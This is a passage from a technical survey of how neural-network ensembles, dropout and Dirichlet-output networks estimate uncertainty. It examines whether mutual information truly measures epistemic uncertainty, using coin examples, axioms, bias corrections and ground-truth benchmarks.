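| Last-layer Laplace | One run and a curvature estimate | One pass and $T$ draws of the last layer | Around one solution, last layer only |
| SWAG | One run and some extra epochs | $T$ passes | Around one solution |
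| Deep ensemble | $T$ runs | $T$ passes | At up to $T$ solutions |
| HMC | Very many gradients over all the data | $T$ passes | Across the posterior, if the chain runs long enough |

How much disagreement is lost by staying near one solution? Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with small language models, which are classifiers of the next character. They let the members share the early part of training and then separated them, continuing each on the remaining data in a different order. Their measure of disagreement nearly matches mutual information when the members' predictions are similar. If $f$ is the shared fraction of training, their fit for the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, is

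$$\text{share lost}\approx 0.857\,f^{\,0.445}$$

Separating the members halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement, and separating them with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. The second figure is extrapolated, because the latest separation tested was at 62.5% of the run. LoRA ensembles, in which each member adds small trainable matrices to the same frozen network, had a quarter to half as much disagreement as members that separated at the same late point and retrained all their weights.

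Ravanbakhsh and colleagues regard this as a possible limitation of SWAG and other methods that model the surroundings of a single solution. They did not test SWAG, and SWAG's Gaussian can spread more widely than the path it was fitted to. They also found that disagreement is not valuable in itself. A training penalty that pushed the members apart increased disagreement at every model size, but it made the individual members worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained.

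### How many models are enough

The two-model example in the previous section gave only half the correct model uncertainty on average. The variance approximation, $\frac12\sum_c\sigma_c^2/\bar p_c$, gives the size of this bias for any number of models. A variance measured around the sample's own mean is on average $(T-1)/T$ times the true variance, because the mean shifts towards whichever values one happened to draw. To second order, therefore,

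$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_T\big]\approx\frac{T-1}{T}\,I$$

The estimate is about 20% too low with five models and 3% too low with thirty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply it by $T/(T-1)$ to correct for this, but note that the members of their ensembles are not generally independent draws from one distribution.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact shortfall is the expected KL divergence from the average of $T$ models to the average of infinitely many. No fixed factor corrects it for every input. For the capital letter, the expected estimate with five models is 0.528 instead of 0.637, which is 17% too low, not 20%.

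Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife instead, a correction that compares the full estimate with estimates that leave out one model at a time. The correction applies only to the predictive uncertainty:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{JK}}=T\,H(\bar p)-\frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H(\bar p_{-i})$$

Here $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average without model $i$, so the correction needs no extra passes. For the letter with five models, it raises the expected model uncertainty to 0.659, about 3% too high. But individual values can exceed the theoretical maximum of $\log 2=0.693$. If three of the five models predict "4" and two predict "9", the corrected model uncertainty is 0.741.

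A factor that is the same for all inputs does not change their ranking, so it does not affect AUROC. The bias matters when someone sets a threshold with thirty dropout passes and then deploys the classifier with five, or compares the share of model uncertainty across ensembles of different sizes. It can also change the ranking by predictive uncertainty, because the entropy of the average falls short by the same absolute amount as model uncertainty does. The smeared digit has a predictive uncertainty of 0.693 with any number of models. The letter approaches the same value as the number of models grows, but with five models its expected value is only 0.584, so it will usually rank below the smear.

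Sampling noise is often the bigger problem for a ranking. With five models, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them come from the same group, which makes the letter's model uncertainty zero. With ten models, the chance is 1 in 512. This noise reorders inputs whose true values are close, and no correction factor removes it. Christensen and colleagues also point out that model uncertainty cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of classes, whichever is smaller. Five models on a problem with 1,000 classes can reach at most 1.61 nats, although the number of classes alone would allow 6.91.

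### One network that outputs a distribution

Running $T$ models on every input is expensive. A Dirichlet-output network instead needs one pass, and returns a whole distribution over class probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class and the density

$$f(p;\alpha)\propto\prod_{c=1}^{C}p_c^{\alpha_c-1}$$

The Dirichlet distribution's mean for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$. A large $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution around the mean, and setting every $\alpha_c$ to 1 makes it flat. In practice, one replaces the softmax with a function that returns positive numbers.

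The three uncertainties then have closed forms, which Tsiligkaridis (2019) gives in *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. Predictive uncertainty is the entropy of the mean, and model uncertainty becomes

$$I(y;p)=-\sum_{c}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big(\log\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}-\psi(\alpha_c+1)+\psi(\alpha_0+1)\Big)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With two classes, $\alpha=(100,100)$ gives a predictive uncertainty of 0.693 and a model uncertainty of 0.0025, as one would want for the smeared digit. The flat $\alpha=(1,1)$ has the same predictive uncertainty but a model uncertainty of 0.193. Another common score is the vacuity, $C/\alpha_0$, which is 0.01 for the smear and 1 for the flat distribution.

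This mutual information is between the label and the class probabilities, not the parameters. The network has only one setting of its weights, and *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that this rules out estimating epistemic uncertainty from a posterior over weights. The Dirichlet shape is also restrictive, and Toure and Stephens object that the predictions of real sampled networks rarely follow it. Tsiligkaridis's network, for instance, keeps every $\alpha_c$ at 1 or above, so its distribution is flat or has a single peak and cannot represent two opposed groups of models like those for the letter.

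The methods also differ in how the network learns to return a flat distribution for unfamiliar inputs. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), prior networks train on OOD examples, while posterior networks avoid the need for them by using a density model of the features. Evidential deep learning relies only on its loss, which combines the expected prediction error with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from the flat Dirichlet.

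### Can a loss function teach model uncertainty?

The training data contain labels but no examples of correct model uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine which outputs minimise the losses without such examples. Without the penalty, the best output puts all the weight on a single prediction. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss at the mean of a distribution is never higher than the average loss of predictions drawn from it. For a coin, the optimal output therefore shows no uncertainty about the bias, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or a million.

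The penalty prevents this, but the reported uncertainty then depends largely on $\lambda$, which the experimenter chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated fair coins and measured the entropy of the best-fitting distribution over the bias, on a scale from 0 to 9.97 bits. After ten tosses, the average entropy was 0 with $\lambda=0.00001$, 7.38 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 9.96 with $\lambda=10$. With $\lambda=10$, it was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses.

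In the simulation, the entropy fell steadily as tosses accumulated. This fits poorly with the argument of Bengs and colleagues, who say that the penalty applies to every training example, so its influence should not fade. If the penalty applies to every example, the best distribution depends on the data only through the proportion of heads, which stays near one half. One would expect the simulated decline if the penalty applied only once, to the whole data set.

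Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, make the dependence on $\lambda$ exact. They show that several losses, including those of posterior networks and one form of prior network, amount to fitting the same kind of target. For a flat prior and no OOD training data, the target at an input with true class probabilities $\eta_c$ works out as a Dirichlet with

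$$\alpha_c=1+\frac{\eta_c}{\lambda}$$

This target does not depend on the number of training examples. With unlimited data, the model uncertainty for a fair coin should be zero, but the target gives 0.140 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.005 with $\lambda=0.01$. The sum $\alpha_0=C+1/\lambda$ is the same for every input from the training distribution, so at the optimum the vacuity would not distinguish inputs that the training data covers well from those it covers sparsely. In a regular statistical model, by contrast, the mutual information falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples once the sample is large, according to an analysis in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025).

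The original evidential loss uses squared error and a different target, but its penalty weight also needs tuning. The implementation in *probly* (2026) uses a final weight of 1.0 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches the same negative answer by comparing the learned distribution with a reference, the variation one would see across repeated training sets. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice. That is reasonable for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that these networks work best as OOD detectors and succeed despite poor estimates of uncertainty. But the defence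 does not make the numbers valid measures of how much more data would help. Shen and colleagues propose training a Dirichlet network to imitate models fitted to resampled data, which again requires training several models.

### Regions where dropout is wrongly certain

Sampling avoids the problem of the missing target, but the samples may leave out most of the posterior. Smith and Gal illustrated this on MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each digit to a point and can turn any point back into an image. Each point had only two coordinates, so they could decode images from all over the plane, classify each one with a dropout network and map the uncertainty.

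The map looked reasonable close to the real digits. Between the clusters of different digits, where the images were ambiguous, predictive uncertainty was high and mutual information was low. Further out, the map had "holes", regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network was confident. It classified one shapeless image as a "2" with high confidence. In other regions far from the data, predictive uncertainty was high but mutual information was low, so the passes gave similarly uncertain predictions when their predictions should have differed.

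Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout capturing only the region around one solution. They trained several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled their passes, which filled some of the holes. Their evidence is visual and comes from one data set, and they don't report how much of the plane was affected. They warn that the pooled samples approximate the posterior well only if it has many peaks of similar weight and training reaches each about equally often.

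### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

Deep ensembles have a different weakness. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected model uncertainty to fall with more training data and rise with more parameters. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, and dropout networks with 30 passes, across a grid of model sizes and training-set sizes.

On MNIST, more data reduced model uncertainty as expected, but so did more parameters. On CIFAR-10, large models trained on few images had very low model uncertainty, when it should have been highest. This is the "epistemic uncertainty hole" in the paper's title. In ten convolutional networks, model uncertainty similarly rose as the training set grew towards a thousand images and fell only after that.

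This seriously impaired OOD detection in parts of the grid. Fellaji and Pennerath used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs for the CIFAR-10 models. The AUROC fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, for large models trained on little data and for small models trained on a lot of data. They had no explanation for the second case. Detection worked well for large models trained on plenty of data, which is how people usually train classifiers, so the hole is mostly a concern for small data sets.

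Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. If many networks are divided into groups and each group's average prediction is treated as a single model, larger groups produce averages closer to the overall mean. Disagreement between the groups therefore shrinks toward zero, even though the networks inside them disagree as much as before. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply, while the AUROC for detecting those images fell slowly. He hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts in the same way.

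The claim about explicit groups follows from arithmetic, but the hypothesis about wide networks is harder to test. Kirsch trained ten masks that each select a different part of one wide MNIST network. The ten sub-models had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks. But the training objective favored differences between masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement that the experiment was meant to reveal.

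Kirsch also tested large image networks pretrained on ImageNet. These networks average their features over regions of the image just before the final layer. He removed that step to get a separate prediction for each region, and treated the regions as ensemble members. With the residual networks, rejecting the inputs with the highest mutual information gave better accuracy on the rest than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original network, but calibration was worse. The advantage shrank after he rescaled the networks' confidence, and he calls the results "mixed but promising". Regions can also disagree because the object fills only some of them, which has little to do with uncertainty about parameters.

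Christensen and colleagues found that the formula is part of the cause. Suppose four of five models are certain of the first class and the fifth gives it 0.9. The averaged prediction is 0.98/0.02, with a predictive uncertainty of 0.098, of which 0.065 is data uncertainty and 0.033 is model uncertainty. They prove for two classes, and conjecture for more, that no other set of five models with this predictive uncertainty has a larger model uncertainty. If the number of models were unlimited, 2% of them could be certain of the second class and the rest certain of the first, and all of the 0.098 would be model uncertainty. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where a small ensemble's model uncertainty can only be small.

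They then trained EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. In the largest, model uncertainty fell to about 20% of predictive uncertainty, but out-of-distribution detection improved. Kirsch also saw detection improve slightly on MNIST as his networks became wider. Detection depends on the order of the scores, which can stay the same when all of them shrink.

Low disagreement is still harmful when the models make the same mistakes. In one experiment in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, the true model uncertainty was fixed at 0.368 nats, but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for graph-structured data made almost the same predictions, even on shifted inputs,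 where their errors grew. Combining them in an ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

The largest test so far had less discouraging results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared publicly released language models of similar size, some differing only in their random seed and others also in their training recipe. In these families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by about 24% to 37%, while the avoidable part of the models' loss fell faster, by about 36% to 51%. They therefore estimate that disagreement accounts for a larger share of the avoidable loss as models grow. This estimate depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows precisely for text, and for some plausible values the share grows only slowly. The rest of the avoidable loss comes from errors that the models share, which drawing more models in the same way would not expose.

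## Does mutual information measure what a model does not know?

The choice of sampler can change an input's model uncertainty, so we need to know what the right value would be. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 20% but has so little data that the figure is doubtful.

Mutual information measures this doubt if three premises hold:

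1. The model class contains the truth, so some parameter setting gives the correct class probabilities.
2. The sampled models represent what the data leave open, with each possible answer appearing as often as it is plausible.
3. The difference between two entropies is the right scale for turning the spread of the models into a number.

The question of scale arises even with a perfect model class and perfect sampling, so a coin is enough to examine it.

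### Properties of a good measure

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that measures of uncertainty should have when applied to a belief over predictions. For a coin, a prediction is a probability of heads, $\theta$, and a belief is a distribution over the possible values of $\theta$.

| Property | Requirement | Does mutual information have it? |
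|---|---|---|
| A0 | No uncertainty is negative | Yes |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief puts all its weight on one prediction | Yes |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief | No |
| A3 | Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty (weak version: does not lower them) | Yes, although Wimmer and colleagues say no |
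| A4 | Moving a belief towards the even prediction, without changing its shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Does not apply |
| A5 | Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

The failure of A2 is the best known. Suppose nobody has tossed the coin, and every bias seems equally probable. The averaged prediction is one half, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the possible coins is

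$$\int_0^1\big[-\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\frac12$$

This leaves a mutual information of 0.193. Suppose instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and both seem equally probable. The averaged prediction is again one half, but each possible coin has zero entropy. The mutual information is therefore 0.693, the highest value possible with two classes.

Wimmer and colleagues give the mutual information as 0.28 bits for the uniform belief and 1.00 bits for the belief that the coin always lands the same way. They consider this order wrong because the uniform belief is a common way to represent complete ignorance, while someone who knows that the coin always lands the same way, but not which way, clearly knows something. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and not ignorance.

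However, A2 conflicts with the strict version of A3. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the coin is tossed once, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. For any given $\theta$ the average result is $\theta$, so replacing $\theta$ with the result spreads the belief out around the same mean. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which matches the belief that the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Strict A3 requires this belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, which contradicts A2. A2 and weak A3 together would require the two to have equal epistemic uncertainty. Variance, like mutual information, is higher for the two-headed or two-tailed belief, at 1/4 compared with 1/12 for the uniform one.

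The claim that mutual information violates A3 appears to be mistaken. Entropy is concave, so spreading a belief around a fixed mean lowers the average entropy of its predictions. Predictive uncertainty stays the same, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, grows. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from an even split between $\theta=0.45$ and $\theta=0.95$ to the uniform belief, which changes the mean. Even there, mutual information rises from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

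Mutual information does violate A5. Two models that give the first class 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, while two that give it 0.85 and 0.95 have 0.014, nearly three times as much for the same distance. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform beliefs on the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85. They print 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the exact values are closer together, at 0.039 and 0.043. Whether the violation is a fault depends on how one thinks distances between probabilities should be measured. Raising the chance of a disease from 5% to 15% triples it, and one can reasonably want a larger score for that than for a change from 45% to 55%.

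*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) keeps versions of A3 and A5 but replaces entropy with distances. It measures a belief's uncertainty by its distance from a reference belief that represents complete certainty.

### What one toss reveals

The main argument for mutual information is that it measures expected information gain, which is what Houlsby and colleagues proposed it for. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, a single toss shows which, removing all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. A single toss of a coin with an unknown bias gives much less information. If it lands heads, the density over the probability of heads, $\theta$, changes from flat to $2\theta$. Even a strong tails bias remains possible, and the gain is 0.193 nats.

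The order changes when one plans to toss the coin many times. Starting from the uniform belief, the expected information about the bias from $n$ tosses is

$$\log(n+1)+\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\log\binom{n}{k}-\frac n2$$

| Tosses | Every bias equally probable | Two heads or two tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 0.660 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.693 |

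From the seventh toss on, the person who started with the uniform belief has more to learn. So Wimmer and colleagues are right that mutual information, which covers only the next label, does not measure total ignorance about the parameters.

For prediction, the original order makes sense. If a person with the uniform belief learned the true bias, they would still face an average entropy of 0.5 nats per toss. Knowing the bias would improve their predictions by only 0.193 nats on average. A person who learned which of the two trick coins is on the table could predict every toss.

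Schweighofer and colleagues defend the same order in their 2023 paper. They imagine a machine with a button and two lights, where the same light comes on every time but nobody has pressed the button yet. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is highest in this state, because it depends on how much the possible models' predictions differ, not on how many models are possible.

The formula counts the other 0.5 nats as data uncertainty, which is harder to defend, because nobody has any data about the coin and its true entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value. It would be a sensible average for someone who knew that the coin came from a factory whose coins have uniformly distributed biases. But someone who knows nothing about the coin would write down the same uniform belief, and by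 using the same figure they would be claiming knowledge they don't have. Wimmer and colleagues therefore ask whether probability distributions can represent ignorance at all.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any data arrive, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin. They suggest that the difference could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy-based scores avoid this result only because mutual information is below its maximum under a uniform belief, which is the behaviour they object to.

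### Comparing models in pairs

Schweighofer and colleagues accept that mutual information should depend on how far predictions differ, but they object to measuring each model's distance from an average that may match no plausible model. With the two trick coins, for instance, the average is a fair coin, which everyone has ruled out. They propose comparing every model with every other model instead:

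$$K=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_t)$$

This average pairwise divergence, $K$, equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, which is the average divergence from $\bar p$ to each model. When the models nearly agree, the two terms are almost equal, so $K$ is about twice the mutual information. For models that give the first class 0.9 and 0.6, $K$ is 0.134 and the mutual information is 0.063. The ratio of $K$ to the mutual information grows as the models disagree more. For the capital letter that half the models classify as a "4" and half as a "9", $K$ is 2.25 and the mutual information is 0.637.

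The pairwise measure $K$ can distinguish beliefs that have almost the same mutual information. An even split between $\theta=0.2$ and $\theta=0.8$ and the uniform belief both have a mutual information of 0.193 to three decimals, but $K$ is 0.416 for the split and 0.5 for the uniform belief.

$K$ does not satisfy A2 either, since it is infinite for the two trick coins. Schweighofer and colleagues regard this as correct, because someone who was certain of heads would be infinitely surprised by tails. In practice, it makes $K$ sensitive to extreme probabilities, so the models need to be well calibrated. If the models in the letter example gave their top class a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, $K$ would double to 4.60, while mutual information would rise only from 0.637 to 0.692.

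### Nine measures in one table

A later paper by the same group arranges these choices in a grid. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the cross-entropy between the prediction in use, $q$, and the true class probabilities, $p^*$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q\,;p^*)=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

They call the entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence epistemic uncertainty. The true distribution $p^*$ is unknown, so one has to choose which model makes the prediction and what to use in place of $p^*$. Three options for each choice give nine measures. The table lists their epistemic parts, where $p_w$ denotes one chosen model and $p_r$ denotes a reference model.

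| Which model predicts | Truth: one reference model | Truth: the averaged prediction | Truth: each sampled model in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen model | $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\parallel p_r)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\parallel\bar p)$ | Mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\parallel p_t)$ |
| The average of all models | $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\parallel p_r)$ | 0 | Reverse mutual information |
| A model drawn afresh each time | Mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\parallel p_r)$ | Mutual information | Average pairwise divergence |

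A single reference model is a crude substitute for the truth, but it can be useful in speculative decoding, for example, where a small language model drafts text and a large one serves as the standard. A comparison is sure to be finite only if it compares either the averaged prediction or a freshly drawn model with the averaged prediction.

The middle column shows how much the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of predicting model. For the same data and models, predictive uncertainty is the same whether the average or a freshly drawn model predicts. If the average predicts and also stands in for the truth, all of this uncertainty counts as aleatoric and the epistemic part is zero. If a freshly drawn model predicts, the epistemic part is the mutual information.

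This seems awkward for mutual information, because people who train an ensemble normally deploy its average, and Schweighofer and colleagues call drawing a new model for each prediction unrealistic. But they mention that the truth can also go first in the cross-entropy, as it does in the usual log loss. Mutual information is then the expected extra loss from deploying the average when the truth is one of the sampled models. This is probably its most natural interpretation for an ensemble, and it is similar to the later use of regret. Experiments on errors also suggest that which of the nine measures works best depends on which model makes the prediction.

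### When the samples are wrong

The grid rests on the assumption that the model class contains the truth. Wimmer and colleagues also set this assumption aside because it is hard to treat formally, but their experiments show how much the samples matter. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to squares. With an ensemble, data uncertainty was higher near the boundary between the classes, roughly as they had expected. With a Laplace approximation and the same formula, most of the increase was in model uncertainty.

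They also varied the size of the training set on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Label noise does not depend on the number of images, so a good estimate of data uncertainty should settle at a constant value. They expected the estimate to rise towards that value as the training set grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell.

A direct test of the premises needs a definition of the right answer. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, distinguish two posteriors. The estimator's posterior is the one that the sampled models come from. The reference posterior is what one would get by applying Bayes' rule to the observed data with the prior and noise that really govern the problem. They define total uncertainty as the expected loss of the deployed prediction $\hat p$ when the truth $F$ comes from the reference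 posterior. For log loss, it splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F\big[H(p_F)\big]}_{\text{Bayes error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_F\,\|\,\bar p_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

Here $\bar p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average prediction under the reference posterior. The Bayes error is the loss that would remain even if one knew the truth. The spread is the mutual information under the reference posterior. The deployment gap is the extra loss incurred because the deployed prediction differs from the best one the data support. Epistemic uncertainty is the sum of the spread and the gap. If the model class, prior and sampling are all correct, the deployed and reference posteriors are the same, the gap is zero, and mutual information equals epistemic uncertainty.

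The deployment gap can be much larger than the other parts of the expected loss. Suppose a correct analysis of the data would leave two equally plausible answers, 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99, but every sampled model gives 0.99/0.01. The classifier's predictive uncertainty is 0.056 and its model uncertainty is 0. The true expected loss is 2.308 nats, made up of a Bayes error of 0.056, a spread of 0.637 and a deployment gap of 1.614. Because the sampled models all agree, no score based on their disagreement could reveal this.

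Wizgall and colleagues define the expected loss over all plausible truths, not just the actual one, because a prediction can be right by luck. In a region without data, a model may happen to match the true function. Its actual excess loss there is zero, but there are no data to justify trusting it.

### A benchmark with known posteriors

Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark on this definition. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular data sets and replaced the targets with values from random functions whose distribution they knew. The functions came from Gaussian processes, Bayesian trees and small Bayesian neural networks. Combining the data sets and these three function families with four kinds of noise and two patterns of training coverage gave 312 tasks, and they ran each one with ten random seeds. They compared the rankings produced by 17 methods with the correct rankings using Spearman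 correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

The tasks use regression with squared loss, so they provide only indirect evidence about classifiers. Here, the spread is the variance of the reference posterior, and the deployment gap is the squared distance between the deployed prediction and the reference mean.

The correlations with true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and those with true aleatoric uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.86. The two best methods both used Gaussian processes, one of them on top of a neural network. In the main results, every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread more closely than it followed the sum of spread and gap, although the abstract says "most methods". The estimates therefore partly reflect what the data do not determine, but they miss the errors in the deployed prediction.

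This is expected, because if one could tell from a set of sampled models that their mean was too high at some input, one could lower the prediction. Information about a shared error has to come from elsewhere, such as held-out labels. One method in the benchmark trains a second model to predict the first one's errors on new data. In principle this should capture the gap, but this method and evidential deep learning performed worst. Held-out errors are evidently not enough when the second model learns poorly from them.

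An unfamiliar input can reach the last layer with features similar to those of familiar inputs. To counter this, Wizgall and colleagues also tested spectral normalisation, a constraint on the weights that helps preserve distances between inputs. It raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that use one network's features. It made no difference for ensembles and dropout, which use disagreement between models.

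The methods ranked similarly across data sets, noise types and function families, which makes the comparison more convincing. But methods did somewhat better when their assumptions matched the functions that generated the data. The "correct" uncertainty always depends on a prior that the experimenter chose, and for real photographs nobody knows what that prior should be.

### Bias inside a flexible model class

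Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that bias can remain even when the first premise holds. They divide bias into two parts. Approximation error is the distance from the truth to the best model in the class, and it may be close to zero for a large network. Estimation bias is the distance from that best model to the average model that training finds. Training uses limited data and regularisation, which favours simple functions, so this bias can be large even when the class contains the truth.

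They illustrate this with a regression curve. For inputs below 0.4, the curve oscillates sharply and there is little noise, so epistemic uncertainty should be high and aleatoric uncertainty low. For inputs above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. An ensemble of neural networks failed to follow the oscillations, and its estimates for inputs below 0.4 were the reverse of the correct answer, with high aleatoric uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty.

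The cause is that each network learns a noise level from its own errors. At an input $x$, where $f$ is the true curve and $\hat f$ the fitted one, the learned variance tends towards

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)\approx\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

The network cannot distinguish its own systematic error from noise, and a classifier could have the same problem. If heavy regularisation stops every ensemble member from separating two kinds of crisp digit, they may all return 0.5/0.5. The data uncertainty is then 0.693 and the model uncertainty is zero, exactly as for the smeared digit, but here less regularisation or more data would resolve the uncertainty.

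Jiménez and colleagues also find that ensembles capture only part of the variance. Members that share a training set differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement does not reflect how predictions would change with a different training set. To measure this, they drew 20 new data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was clearly larger than the variance within an ensemble of ten. Training each member on a resampled version of the original data still left the ensemble's variance smaller.

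Wizgall and colleagues object that this comparison averages over data sets that nobody observed, when the question is what remains uncertain given the observed data. For a Bayesian, the variation between hypothetical training sets matters only as a rough guide to the posterior. The benchmark results support the argument about bias, which does not depend on this dispute.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with the help of experts. The first is a sensible rule of thumb, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. In the linear regression example from the previous section, disagreement among the ensemble's members depended on the scale of their starting weights, so a large enough scale would push it above the true Bayesian variance.

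### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to look for the correct measure of ignorance, because researchers are interested in more quantities than the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can distinguish. "Aleatoric uncertainty", for example, can refer to the noise in the training labels, the noise in the test labels, the average entropy of the sampled models, or the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. These quantities are equal only in special cases.

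They propose to begin with a decision and a loss function $\ell(a,y)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the true label is $y$. The uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is the expected cost of the best action:

$$h[p]=\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\ell(a,y)\big]$$

$h$ is the variance if the action is to state a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is log loss. Other decisions give other measures. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a referral to a doctor has a loss of 0.2. The uncertainty is then the smaller of 0.2 and one minus the maximum probability. An input with an averaged prediction of 0.5/0.5 and one with 0.75/0.25 are equally uncertain, because the best action is to refer both. On this view, the properties that Wimmer and colleagues require are not enough to determine which measure is right unless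 we also specify the decision it will be used for.

The reducible part is the amount by which $h$ would fall, on average, after collecting more data. It depends on the loss, the training method and the data one plans to collect. For the capital letter, more digits would hardly help but labelled letters might, and a score computed only from the current models is the same in either case.

Mutual information is then an estimate of this reduction, and it can be a poor one. For the coin with a uniform belief, it is 0.193 nats, which is how much unlimited tosses would lower the predictive entropy on average over all biases. But the entropy will not fall at all if the coin is fair, and it will fall by the full 0.693 nats if the coin has two heads.

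Bickford Smith and colleagues compared mutual information with the actual long-run fall in predictive entropy in two simple problems, where the model class contained the truth and they could compute the posterior exactly. With few observations, the error was often large, but it shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000. Since the model class and the sampling were correct, the error came only from having too little data to forecast what new data would look like. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with small training sets, including the CIFAR-10 results of Wimmer and colleagues, where assuming that all the predictive uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than relying on mutual information.

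Mutual information has been useful for choosing which data to label, possibly because active learning usually looks only one or a few labels ahead. In the same two problems, it estimated how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters better than it estimated the long-run fall in entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that this holds in general, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that mutual information had no advantage over predictive uncertainty in their active learning tests.

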